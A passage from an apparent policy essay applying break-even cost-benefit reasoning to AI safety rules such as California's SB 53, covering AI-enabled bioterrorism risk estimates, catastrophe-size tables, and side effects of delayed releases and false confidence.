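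Rough forecasts may be good enough for a decision like this. The experts' 0.85 points is 85 times the break-even figure, so a rule with that effect would be worth $100 million a year even if they had overestimated it eightyfold. Closed weights and universal DNA screening, however, would probably cost far more than $100 million. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model and arrives at estimates of similar size. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus like influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The extra harm would be about 12,000 expected deaths, or $100 billion, a year. A rule that cost $100 million a year would break even if it prevented a thousandth of that harm.

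But the answer depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Loss from one catastrophe | Cut in yearly probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for damage | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million |

For catastrophes of the smallest size that SB 53 covers, the rule's benefits would exceed its costs only if such events were very likely. But almost any rule looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for such large disasters, because nobody can tell whether a forecast of one in a million is right or wrong by a factor of a hundred. Supporters of a rule should therefore say how large a catastrophe they have in mind and how the rule would interrupt it.

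A process rule could break even without directly making anyone safer. If each year's reports had a 10% chance of exposing a weakness, and fixing it cut the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, the rule would reduce that risk by an average of 0.01 points, even if the fix lasted only a year. Evidence-generating policy relies on this reasoning, but the benefit disappears if nobody acts on the reports.

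### When the rule delays benefits or creates false confidence

The example so far leaves out two side effects that could reverse the result. Here the rule cuts the yearly risk from 0.30% to 0.25%, five times what it needs to break even:

| | Yearly cost | Change in yearly risk | Change in expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | $100 million | −0.05 points | −$500 million | $400 million gain |
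| Delays benefits worth $1 billion | $1.1 billion | −0.05 points | −$500 million | $600 million loss |
| Leads others to drop precautions worth 0.06 points | $100 million | +0.01 points | +$100 million | $200 million loss |

Delaying a useful model may be expensive. If a model would bring $12 billion of benefits a year, holding it back for a month costs about $1 billion. If the delay cost $5 billion a year, the rule would have to cut the risk by 0.51 percentage points to break even, which is impossible because the whole risk is only 0.3%. The benefits could also include better defences, in which case a delay would raise the risk as well as the cost.

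The harm from false confidence is harder to estimate. A legislature that believes it has dealt with AI risk might put off a DNA screening law, or a hospital might trust a certified model and skip its own checks. Something similar happened before Deepwater Horizon, when many observers presumed that the offshore drilling rules were working. Rules that produce reassuring documents seem especially likely to create false confidence, so a process rule isn't necessarily harmless just because it costs little.

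Evaluators can measure these side effects better than they can measure catastrophic risk. Developers know when a model was ready and when they released it. Researchers can ask hospitals and other customers whether they test a model less once an auditor has approved its developer, and they can check whether spending on other defences fell after the law passed.
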